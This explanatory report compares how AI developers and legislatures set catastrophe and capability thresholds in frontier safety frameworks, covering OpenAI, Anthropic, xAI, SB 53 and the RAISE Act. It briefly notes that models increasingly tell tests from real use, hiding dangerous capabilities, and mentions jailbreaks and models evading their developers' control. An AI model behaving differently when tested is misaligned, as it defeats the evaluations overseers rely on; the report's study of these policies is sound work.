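# How catastrophe thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks were chosen and how they have changed

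## What a safety framework's threshold consists of

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Its core is a set of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer will take specified protective steps before going further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect on September 19, 2023. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below an acceptable level. The conditional form suits dangers that have not yet appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI,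 Google and Meta, argued in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a concrete trigger keeps developers from building strong protection too early or too late.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The practice spread after May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to publish their own by accepting the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named six signatories with no framework yet, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR found capability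 thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

Developers also keep revising these policies. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, and that version was still current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). To judge whether a new version constrains a company more or less than the old one, readers need to compare four separate parts: the harm definition, the capability threshold, the test or judgment used to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and the consequence of reaching it.

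### The four layers in one biological-weapons threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold for biological and chemical capability that shows all four. OpenAI calls it "High."

The harm definition sets the scale of damage that the policy addresses. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can measure a finished model against these figures, because the harm has not happened, so OpenAI uses them earlier, when it decides which kinds of capability to track. A capability qualifies if there is a plausible route from it to harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be severe by the definition, new compared with what people could already bring about, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Biological and chemical capability meets these criteria, but the wording of the High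 threshold contains no death count.

The capability threshold describes what a model can do, as a proxy for the harm it could cause. A model reaches High if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let a novice, meaning someone with basic technical training in a relevant field, make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a fact that a novice could have found with a search engine that year does not count. The difference is usually called uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with what that person could do without it.

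This sentence specifies who receives the help, what they make with it, how much help is enough, and what the help is compared with. Other developers have set these differently, so a model can cross one company's bioweapons threshold but not another's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, but the help must extend to deploying a weapon as well as creating or obtaining it. Microsoft's "high" level, which METR reproduces, covers uplift to a doctoral-level expert working on a novel threat as well as uplift to a medium-skilled person working on a known one.

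Someone then has to decide whether a particular model fits the description. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may find a way around refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or recommend deeper study, such as expert probing or laboratory trials. OpenAI uses the scores to inform the decision but also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence."

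*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, observed that OpenAI's framework does not go into the details of the tests. OpenAI could presumably replace the questions or move the indicative scores without editing the framework. Such gaps are not unique to OpenAI. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that updated frameworks from five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. The tests are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

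The consequence is what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. When a model reaches High biological capability, OpenAI requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, including protection against theft. OpenAI's examples include training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals), monitoring how people use it, and giving access only to people the company trusts.

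The consequence also requires someone to judge how much safeguarding is enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate threshold. It distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds," which mark a dangerous ability, from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment, which a model with that ability must meet after the developer has added safeguards. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At the next level up, Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

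### Loosening one layer at a time

Each of the four layers can change independently. The wording in this table is invented. The "before" column, read from top to bottom, forms one complete commitment.

| Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | "A catastrophe is an event that kills 1,000 or more people." | "A catastrophe is an event that kills 10,000 or more people." |
| Capability threshold | "The model gives a novice significant help with any step in making a known biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe." | "The model gives a novice significant help with every step in making a known biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe." |
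| Test or judgment | "We treat a model as over the threshold unless our tests rule the capability out." | "We treat a model as over the threshold once our tests establish the capability." |
| Consequence | "We will not release the model until tested safeguards against misuse are in place." | "We will release the model with whatever safeguards against misuse are practicable at the time." |

Suppose a developer's tests clearly show that a new model is little use to a novice who wants to obtain a certain bacterium. The tests don't settle whether the model gives significant help with growing the bacterium. An attack with it might kill 3,000 people.

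Under the "before" text, the developer must have tested safeguards in place before releasing the model, because the possible attack is large enough, help with a single step is enough, and the tests have not ruled that help out. Any one of four changes to this text would allow release without those safeguards. If the harm definition is 10,000 deaths, the attack is no longer a catastrophe and the policy does not cover it. If "any step" becomes "every step," the model falls below the threshold because it fails at obtaining the organism. If the tests must establish the capability, inconclusive results leave the model below the threshold. With the looser consequence, the model still crosses the threshold, but the developer may release it anyway.

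Comparing only the death counts in the two versions would reveal the first of these edits but not the others. One of the others replaces a single word, "any", with "every". Another changes the burden of proof, and where that burden lies has affected real decisions. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. If those companies had waited for proof that the help was real, the same test results might have led them to release the models without those safeguards.

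Death counts can also mislead because a new figure may change nothing in practice. OpenAI estimates that a novel pathogen of the worst class could kill millions of people. If it raised its harm definition from thousands of deaths to tens of thousands, biological capability would still qualify for tracking, and the wording of the High threshold would not change. Some frameworks can't be compared this way because they define catastrophe without a number of deaths. Anthropic, for example, now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples.

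Developers can also tighten each layer, as the table shows when read from right to left, or tighten one layer while loosening another in the same revision. A company that changed "every step" to "any step" while adopting the looser consequence would bring more models under its policy but promise less about each of them. Counting the tightened and loosened clauses would not show whether the new policy was stronger, because that depends on which models the company expects to build.

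### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Uplift and risk both need a point of comparison. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses whether or not other developers' models also pose it.

A hypothetical example shows how much absolute and marginal risk can differ. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack over ten years is 10 in 1,000 without advanced AI, and a new model would raise it to 15 in 1,000 if it were the only one of its kind. But a competitor has already released a similar model without good safeguards, so the chance is already 15 in 1,000, and the new release raises it only to 16 in 1,000. The new model's absolute risk is 5 in 1,000, while its marginal risk is 1 in 1,000. A developer that uses the marginal figure may reasonably conclude that withholding its model would achieve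 very little.

Small increases can add up over repeated releases. After five more releases that each add 1 in 1,000, the chance is 21 in 1,000, more than double where it began, though none of these later releases made much difference alone. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep." It also points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else. But it argues that a fixed historical standard does not reflect changes in the world and may handicap careful developers when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum regards the choice between the two approaches as an open question.

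A capability threshold defined against a moving baseline can loosen without any edit to its text. If uplift means improvement over whatever is publicly available today, each capable model released to the public makes the next one look less dangerous. OpenAI prevents this for its High biological threshold by using a fixed 2021 baseline. According to the Forum's mid-2025 account, Amazon and Microsoft measured uplift against existing tools, with Microsoft including models that anyone can download, and Meta asked whether an outcome was new even compared with what other leading models made possible. Anthropic then used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk.

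Even when a capability threshold uses a fixed baseline, the response it triggers can depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic may also consider marginal risk when deciding whether to proceed, but it commits to disclosing when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little risk. Without that disclosure, outsiders could mistake a small added risk for a small total risk.

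### The names developers use

Each company uses its own terms for these levels, and similar terms do not refer to similar things. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries are based on the framework texts that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Developer | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level (ASL) | A set of safeguards; the current policy uses the term only for protections on existing models |
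| OpenAI | High | A capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm |
| OpenAI | Critical | A capability that brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, without ready precedent |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | A capability at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm |
| Meta | Moderate, high | The amount of uplift a model gives toward a defined threat scenario |
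| Meta | Critical | A model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario; Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

"Critical" is the word most likely to cause confusion, because developers use it differently. At OpenAI it is the upper of two capability levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach it, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August. At Google DeepMind, "critical" is part of the name of every capability threshold, including the lowest. Meta uses it to rate the risk of a model in its planned form of release, so the same model could in principle be rated differently as a closed service and as a free download. Anthropic's levels, such as "ASL-3", name the protections that apply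 once a model reaches a threshold, so they are not equivalent to OpenAI's "High", which names a level of capability.

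## How the figures for deaths, damage and dangerous capability were chosen

All of these levels stand in for some amount of harm, and the companies and legislatures that have quantified that harm disagree widely. The minimum death toll they treat as catastrophic ranges from 51 to thousands, and the minimum damage from $500 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few of them have explained why they chose their figures.

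### The definitions side by side

Anthropic set the pattern for the largest figures in its first policy, published in September 2023. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the policy's concern with "large-scale devastation", for which Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation had to be such that it would not have happened without the model.

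OpenAI published its own definition three months later. It used the same damage figure, hundreds of billions of dollars, but referred to death or severe harm to "many individuals" without giving a number. OpenAI's 2025 framework changed this to thousands of people.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a much smaller scale. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) concentrated on requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. The same words appear in xAI's August 2025 framework. In xAI's December 2025 framework the company replaced them with the definition in California law, and the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 has no death toll or sum of damage at all.

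California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered "mass casualties," without specifying a number, or at least $500 million in damage. Its successor, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

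Under SB 53, the model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The statute requires both the casualty figure and one of these kinds of conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists them as if any one were enough.

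New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum also considered the act's standard narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. After Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, the legislature amended the act to follow California's definition, including the figure of more than 50 people.

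Several definitions have no figure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers "systemic" risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm," and Meta uses scenarios to describe catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic has replaced its 2023 figures with the plain meaning of "catastrophic," and addresses definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents.

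A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an AI model, acting without human supervision, carries out a cyberattack on a region's hospitals and power grid. This single incident kills 80 people, seriously injures nobody else, and causes $600 million in property damage.

| Definition | Scale of harm | Main conditions | Does the event meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | A model directly causes the harm | No |
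| Anthropic, 2026 | No figure | Examples are existential threats and destabilization of global systems | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Death of or severe harm to "many individuals," or hundreds of billions of dollars | None on the type of incident | Arguable |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None on the type of incident | No |
| xAI, February and August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No |
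| xAI, December 2025 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, on deaths |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | Four areas of risk | A matter of judgment |
| Google DeepMind | No figure ("severe harm") | Set by its capability thresholds | A matter of judgment |
| Meta, 2025 | No figure | Listed threat scenarios | A matter of judgment |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million | For damage alone: a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or crime by a model with limited oversight | Yes, on damage |
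| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Single incident and listed conduct | Yes, on deaths |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | A mass-casualty weapon, or crime by a model without meaningful human intervention | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, on deaths |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Systemic risk | A matter of judgment |

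SB 1047, which was vetoed, covers the event because of the damage, while SB 53, which became law, covers it because of the deaths. The damage is too small to qualify under SB 53. The deaths might also qualify under SB 1047, but this is uncertain because the bill's term "mass casualties" has no fixed meaning.

Whether an event counts as catastrophic can depend as much on how it happened as on the numbers. If a human hacker had directed the attack and used the model only for advice, SB 53's definition would not cover it, even if it killed thousands, because a person was in charge and the model did not escape anyone's control. An earlier draft of the bill did count help with a cyberattack, but the event would have been too small to qualify because the threshold was still more than 100 people.

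OpenAI uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An incident that killed 80 people would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework.

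### The reasons on record

OpenAI has published the most direct explanation of a company's figure, in a single sentence. It says it set "a high bar" so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and adds that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This gives a reason for a large figure but doesn't explain why it is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which risks to track, but names no source for the number.

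Anthropic did not clearly justify its 2023 figures, which is one of Kasirzadeh's main complaints. xAI gave no reason for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion. Its switch in December 2025 is easier to explain, because xAI presented the new version of its framework as complying with SB 53 and quoted the statute's definition in a footnote.

SB 53's legislative record does not settle where its casualty threshold came from. When California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill in July 2025 (*SB 53*, 2025), the threshold was more than 100 people. By September it was more than 50. The summary that opens the committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed to answer its opponents, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not include the lower casualty threshold,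 which made the definition broader. Neither the July summary nor the September one gives a reason for 100 or for 50.

Other edits to the same definition did narrow it. In July the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," so a string of smaller attacks might have counted together. The September text kept only "a single incident." The bill therefore became looser for a series of attacks that each killed 40 people, even though the change in the death count alone would have made it stricter. The legislature also excluded information that is already public in a similar form, lawful federal activity and losses in the value of shares.

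The text of SB 1047 does not explain the $500 million figure either. Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than that sum. In the passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, he agreed that California should act before a major catastrophe but wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The reason for New York's amended figure is broadly clear, because Hochul presented the revised act as building on California's so that the two states would share a benchmark. New York's figure is therefore based on whatever reasoning lay behind California's.

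Each pair of figures also implies an exchange rate between lives and money, intended or not. xAI's 2025 definition equated 100 deaths with $1 billion, or $10 million per death. The rate in California's SB 53 is $20 million per person, with a serious injury counting the same as a death. At the low end of OpenAI's ranges, 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the rate is $100 million per death. By comparison, US transport officials use about $13 million per life when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. Because OpenAI's rate is so high, purely economic harm has to be enormous to count as severe. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property and killed no one would cause fifty times the damage needed to meet SB 53's threshold but still fall short of OpenAI's. Kasirzadeh argues that choices like these raise "questions of authority and power in defining the value of human life."

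### How other fields set a limit

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. That threshold falls between California's and OpenAI's. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency gives no number and refers instead to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. The Forum found no standard figure among AI developers. It describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, which is lower than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework.

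The British register gives the size and estimated likelihood of each disaster, whereas the AI definitions mostly give only the size. A definition that calls a risk of 2,000 deaths severe doesn't specify whether a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of it would be tolerable.

Nuclear regulators have set that second number. In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add almost nothing to the risks its neighbors already face, and it set the limit at one-tenth of one percent of those risks. If ordinary accidents kill about 5 in every 10,000 Americans each year, the yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no higher than 5 in 10 million for an average person living near a plant. A matching goal covers cancer. Because deaths are hard to calculate for each plant, regulators also use a stand-in, the frequency of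 serious damage to the reactor's core, with a benchmark of about once in 10,000 years of operation.

Core damage in nuclear safety is like a capability threshold in an AI framework, because both mark an earlier and more measurable point on the way to harm. But nuclear engineers can calculate the link between core damage and deaths, often using records of component failures. AI developers have no such records for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers also have to consider people trying to defeat the safeguards, whereas most safety rules in industries such as aviation deal with accidents.

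### From a harm to a capability

Developers usually derive a capability threshold from a harm through threat modeling, a method from cybersecurity and national security for working out how an adversary could reach a harmful goal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start from a catastrophe and trace the path back, or start from a model's abilities and consider how they could be misused. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Developers draw on expert workshops, forecasts, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

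An analyst working backward from a biological attack might begin with an outcome such as thousands of deaths from a known pathogen, then list what the attackers would have to do: choose an organism, obtain it, grow it, prepare it for use and release it. The analyst then looks for the task that stops most people who would otherwise try, perhaps one that requires laboratory skill a novice cannot get from a textbook. If a model could supply that skill, the developer writes a description of the ability, which becomes the capability threshold, and then tests for it.

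OpenAI (2023) published its reasoning for each threshold. For cybersecurity, it set the "medium" level at a model that more than doubles an operator's efficiency on key tasks, because the ability to carry out an attack is scarce and people generally learn it from experience. The "high" level included finding ways into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI reasoned that attacks on such systems were rare and valuable, whereas weaker flaw-finding was already cheap to buy, so a model that offered it would remove no real obstacle. For biological and chemical weapons, it set "high" at a model that could help people with only basic training, because such help would greatly widen the pool of possible attackers. OpenAI described all levels above "low" as "speculative" and expected to refine them.

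These explanations are about obstacles and access. With the exception of the very top biological level, they don't work from a number of deaths.

xAI took a different route from the same kind of analysis. With outside specialists, including the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, xAI identified five critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, among them planning, getting around supply controls and performing certain laboratory methods. It then used filters to block detailed help with those steps. Its threat model therefore told it which answers to withhold, and did not produce a description of how capable a model must be before stronger protections apply.

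Most developers have shown less of this work. In a comparison of frameworks from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta outlined its approach, which starts with a catastrophic outcome and moves to its causes and then to particular scenarios. Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risk areas to "early research" and described no formal method for choosing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentioned threat modeling in their frameworks but left out the specific methods, the list of scenarios and the complete risk models. Outsiders therefore cannot check how these companies arrived at their thresholds.

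The thresholds are nevertheless similar, at least for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of its six member companies and found "slight variations" on one threshold. That threshold is essentially whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

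The differences in wording can still affect whether a model crosses the threshold. Amazon required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind referred to a substantial increase in a person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event, so its threshold includes a harm but no number. All six companies used a word such as "significant," "meaningful" or "material" for the amount of help, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers must judge for themselves what it means. The Forum also cautioned that information alone may not get an attacker past practical barriers such as access to a laboratory, so crossing the threshold should prompt further assessment or safeguards but does not by itself prove catastrophic risk.

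The companies agree on capability even though their definitions of harm differ widely and some have none, which suggests that the death tolls did little to shape the thresholds. OpenAI's two documents also suggest this. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its middle tier for biological weapons in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for its High threshold. The harm figure in one document is about forty times smaller than in the other, but the same capability triggers action in both, because a biological attack can easily exceed either figure.

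### Setting the tolerable risk first

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more explicit link. They recommended that companies first set risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much, and use them to help choose capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies would still rely mainly on capability thresholds for everyday decisions, because estimates of risk are not yet reliable enough.

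This order is attractive because it separates the value judgment of how many expected deaths a society should accept from the factual question of how many a given ability would add. A capability threshold set on its own mixes the two, so two people who disagree about it may not know whether one of them tolerates more risk or believes that there are fewer terrorists.

A simple calculation shows what the factual part would involve. The expected additional deaths per year are the number of potential attackers, times the yearly chance that each one tries, times the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the deaths from a successful attack. All the inputs below are invented for illustration.

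| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who might attack | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Increase in chance of success because of the model | 0.1 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| **Additional deaths to expect per year** | **3** | **243** | **19,683** |

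In the middle column, 900 people each have a 3 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives 27 attempts a year. The model adds 0.3 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, which gives 0.081 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every twelve years. At 3,000 deaths per attack, that is 243 extra expected deaths a year. Each low input is a third of the middle one and each high input is three times the middle one, which is modest disagreement for a subject with so little data. When the inputs are multiplied, the high estimate is more than 6,500 times the low one.

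The proposal to set risk thresholds first would require doing the same arithmetic in reverse. Suppose a company decided to tolerate no more than 10 additional expected deaths a year from its model. With the low inputs for everything but the model's effect, it could allow at most one extra success in every 300 attempts. With the middle inputs the limit would be one in 8,100, and with the high inputs one in about 219,000. No laboratory trial with a few dozen volunteers could detect even the largest of these effects. The company would still have to write a capability threshold in words and judge whether a model meets it, but it would have shown its assumptions about attackers and deaths.

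The Frontier Model Forum similarly regards risk thresholds as the most direct measure but hard to apply reliably, and capability thresholds as a workable compromise.

### The case that the numbers are unsound

Kasirzadeh, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from evidence such as test scores. The inference is good if it tracks the real risk and different evaluators would reach the same result. She examined Anthropic's 2023 policy, the most detailed at the time, and raised six problems that she thought also applied to other developers' frameworks.

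She objects to the harm figures because nobody had justified them and because an unjustified figure is easy to manipulate. A company could argue for a higher death-toll threshold so that its model falls into a lower risk category. She recommends that international groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers work out the figures and publish their reasons. Such a group might well produce a more legitimate number, but a company could loosen its policy more by redefining "significant" help.

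Two of the problems arise because Anthropic's 2023 definition counted only devastation that a single model directly caused. Attackers could combine several models that are each below the threshold, or a model could contribute to a disaster through a long chain of events, such as an arms race between states. California's SB 53 partly avoids the second problem by requiring only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm, but it is limited to single incidents and so leaves out damage that builds up gradually.

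The first of the remaining three problems is that Anthropic's safety levels had no upper limit, unlike the four laboratory biosafety levels that inspired them, and Anthropic had yet to define the higher ones. This could allow a company to postpone the hardest requirements. The second is that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every way the model might be used. Third, Kasirzadeh saw a need for a way to hold a developer responsible if it wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe. For the higher levels, she suggested placing the burden of proof on the company, with larger safety margins and a slow, staged release.

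Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue mainly that developers list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those and then proceed as if they had dealt with the total risk. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, including OpenAI's 2023 version, stated how much risk the company would accept after safeguards or described a process for estimating it. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, but it represents only its authors' views.

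Collman and colleagues pay particular attention to missed dangers. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because better prompting or later training may bring out more. A company that treats a poor score as proof that the model lacks an ability can therefore clear a dangerous model by mistake. The researchers also point to an inconsistency at Anthropic, which promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the subject well enough. They argue that a company that understands a risk poorly should report a wide range of possible risk rather than leave it out.

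The three authors propose that companies publish figures for the total risk they expect to create, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk they will accept. The authors point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They think an honest estimate for superintelligent AI would be alarmingly high, but argue that readers who expect only smaller disasters should want the numbers too.

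Developers answer that the science does not yet support such figures. The Frontier Model Forum describes AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative because of the uncertainty, and the numbers that exist often come from expert opinion rather than past events. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. A precise-looking figure could also mislead. If a company published only the figure of 243 deaths from the middle column above, readers might not learn that equally defensible inputs gave 3 or nearly 20,000.

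That is a good argument against publishing a single number, but a weaker one against publishing a range along with the inputs. Collman and colleagues expect outsiders to attack any figure a company releases, and they consider this the purpose of releasing it. A critic who thought 900 potential attackers was far too low could recalculate with a higher number. Companies also already decide how much risk to accept. When OpenAI decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it accepts the remaining risk, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

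The companies have since moved toward their critics on some points. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out the capability. Anthropic now commits to publishing reports that assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

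There is more agreement about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered regulators the most appropriate choice, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the final decision requires public debate and cannot rest with developers alone. California's law still leaves the decision to developers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage, but the probability need only be "foreseeable and material." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that each large developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses, but the state prescribes no standard for setting them.

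## OpenAI: what changed between the 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI set its first thresholds in December 2023 and rewrote them in April 2025, several months before SB 53 became law. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, this was the framework's first revision. OpenAI published the new version with a twelve-item changelog, which readers can check against the two texts.

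### The 2023 rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without people. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

OpenAI planned to score every model twice. The "pre-mitigation" score would come from testing the model without safeguards, including versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. OpenAI would then add safeguards and run the same tests again to get a "post-mitigation" score.

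OpenAI could release a model only if its second, post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored high without safeguards if safeguards brought the score down to medium. It suggested that offering the model only to trusted parties might be one way to lower the score.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, written soon after the launch, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman called the beta "clearly underspecified" because its tests were only illustrations and OpenAI had not yet published any scores. The limits were definite, though, and OpenAI still stood by them shortly before replacing them. Its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments*, dated February 7, 2025, still included the limit on further development.

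### From a score to a judgment

The 2025 version has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says in the changelog that low and medium "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is hard to reconcile with the old rule, which set medium as the limit for release, but it makes more sense as a description of practice. OpenAI also wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the limit had probably never delayed a release.

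Both frameworks allow OpenAI to release a highly capable model if its safeguards are good enough. The main change is in how OpenAI decides whether they are. The 2023 framework required a model to score no higher than "medium risk" after safeguards. The 2025 framework requires a model with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as harm to thousands of people instead of "many individuals." *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change as a willingness to release "high risk" models that OpenAI had previously ruled out, but the 2023 limit already allowed the release of models whose risk was high only before safeguards.

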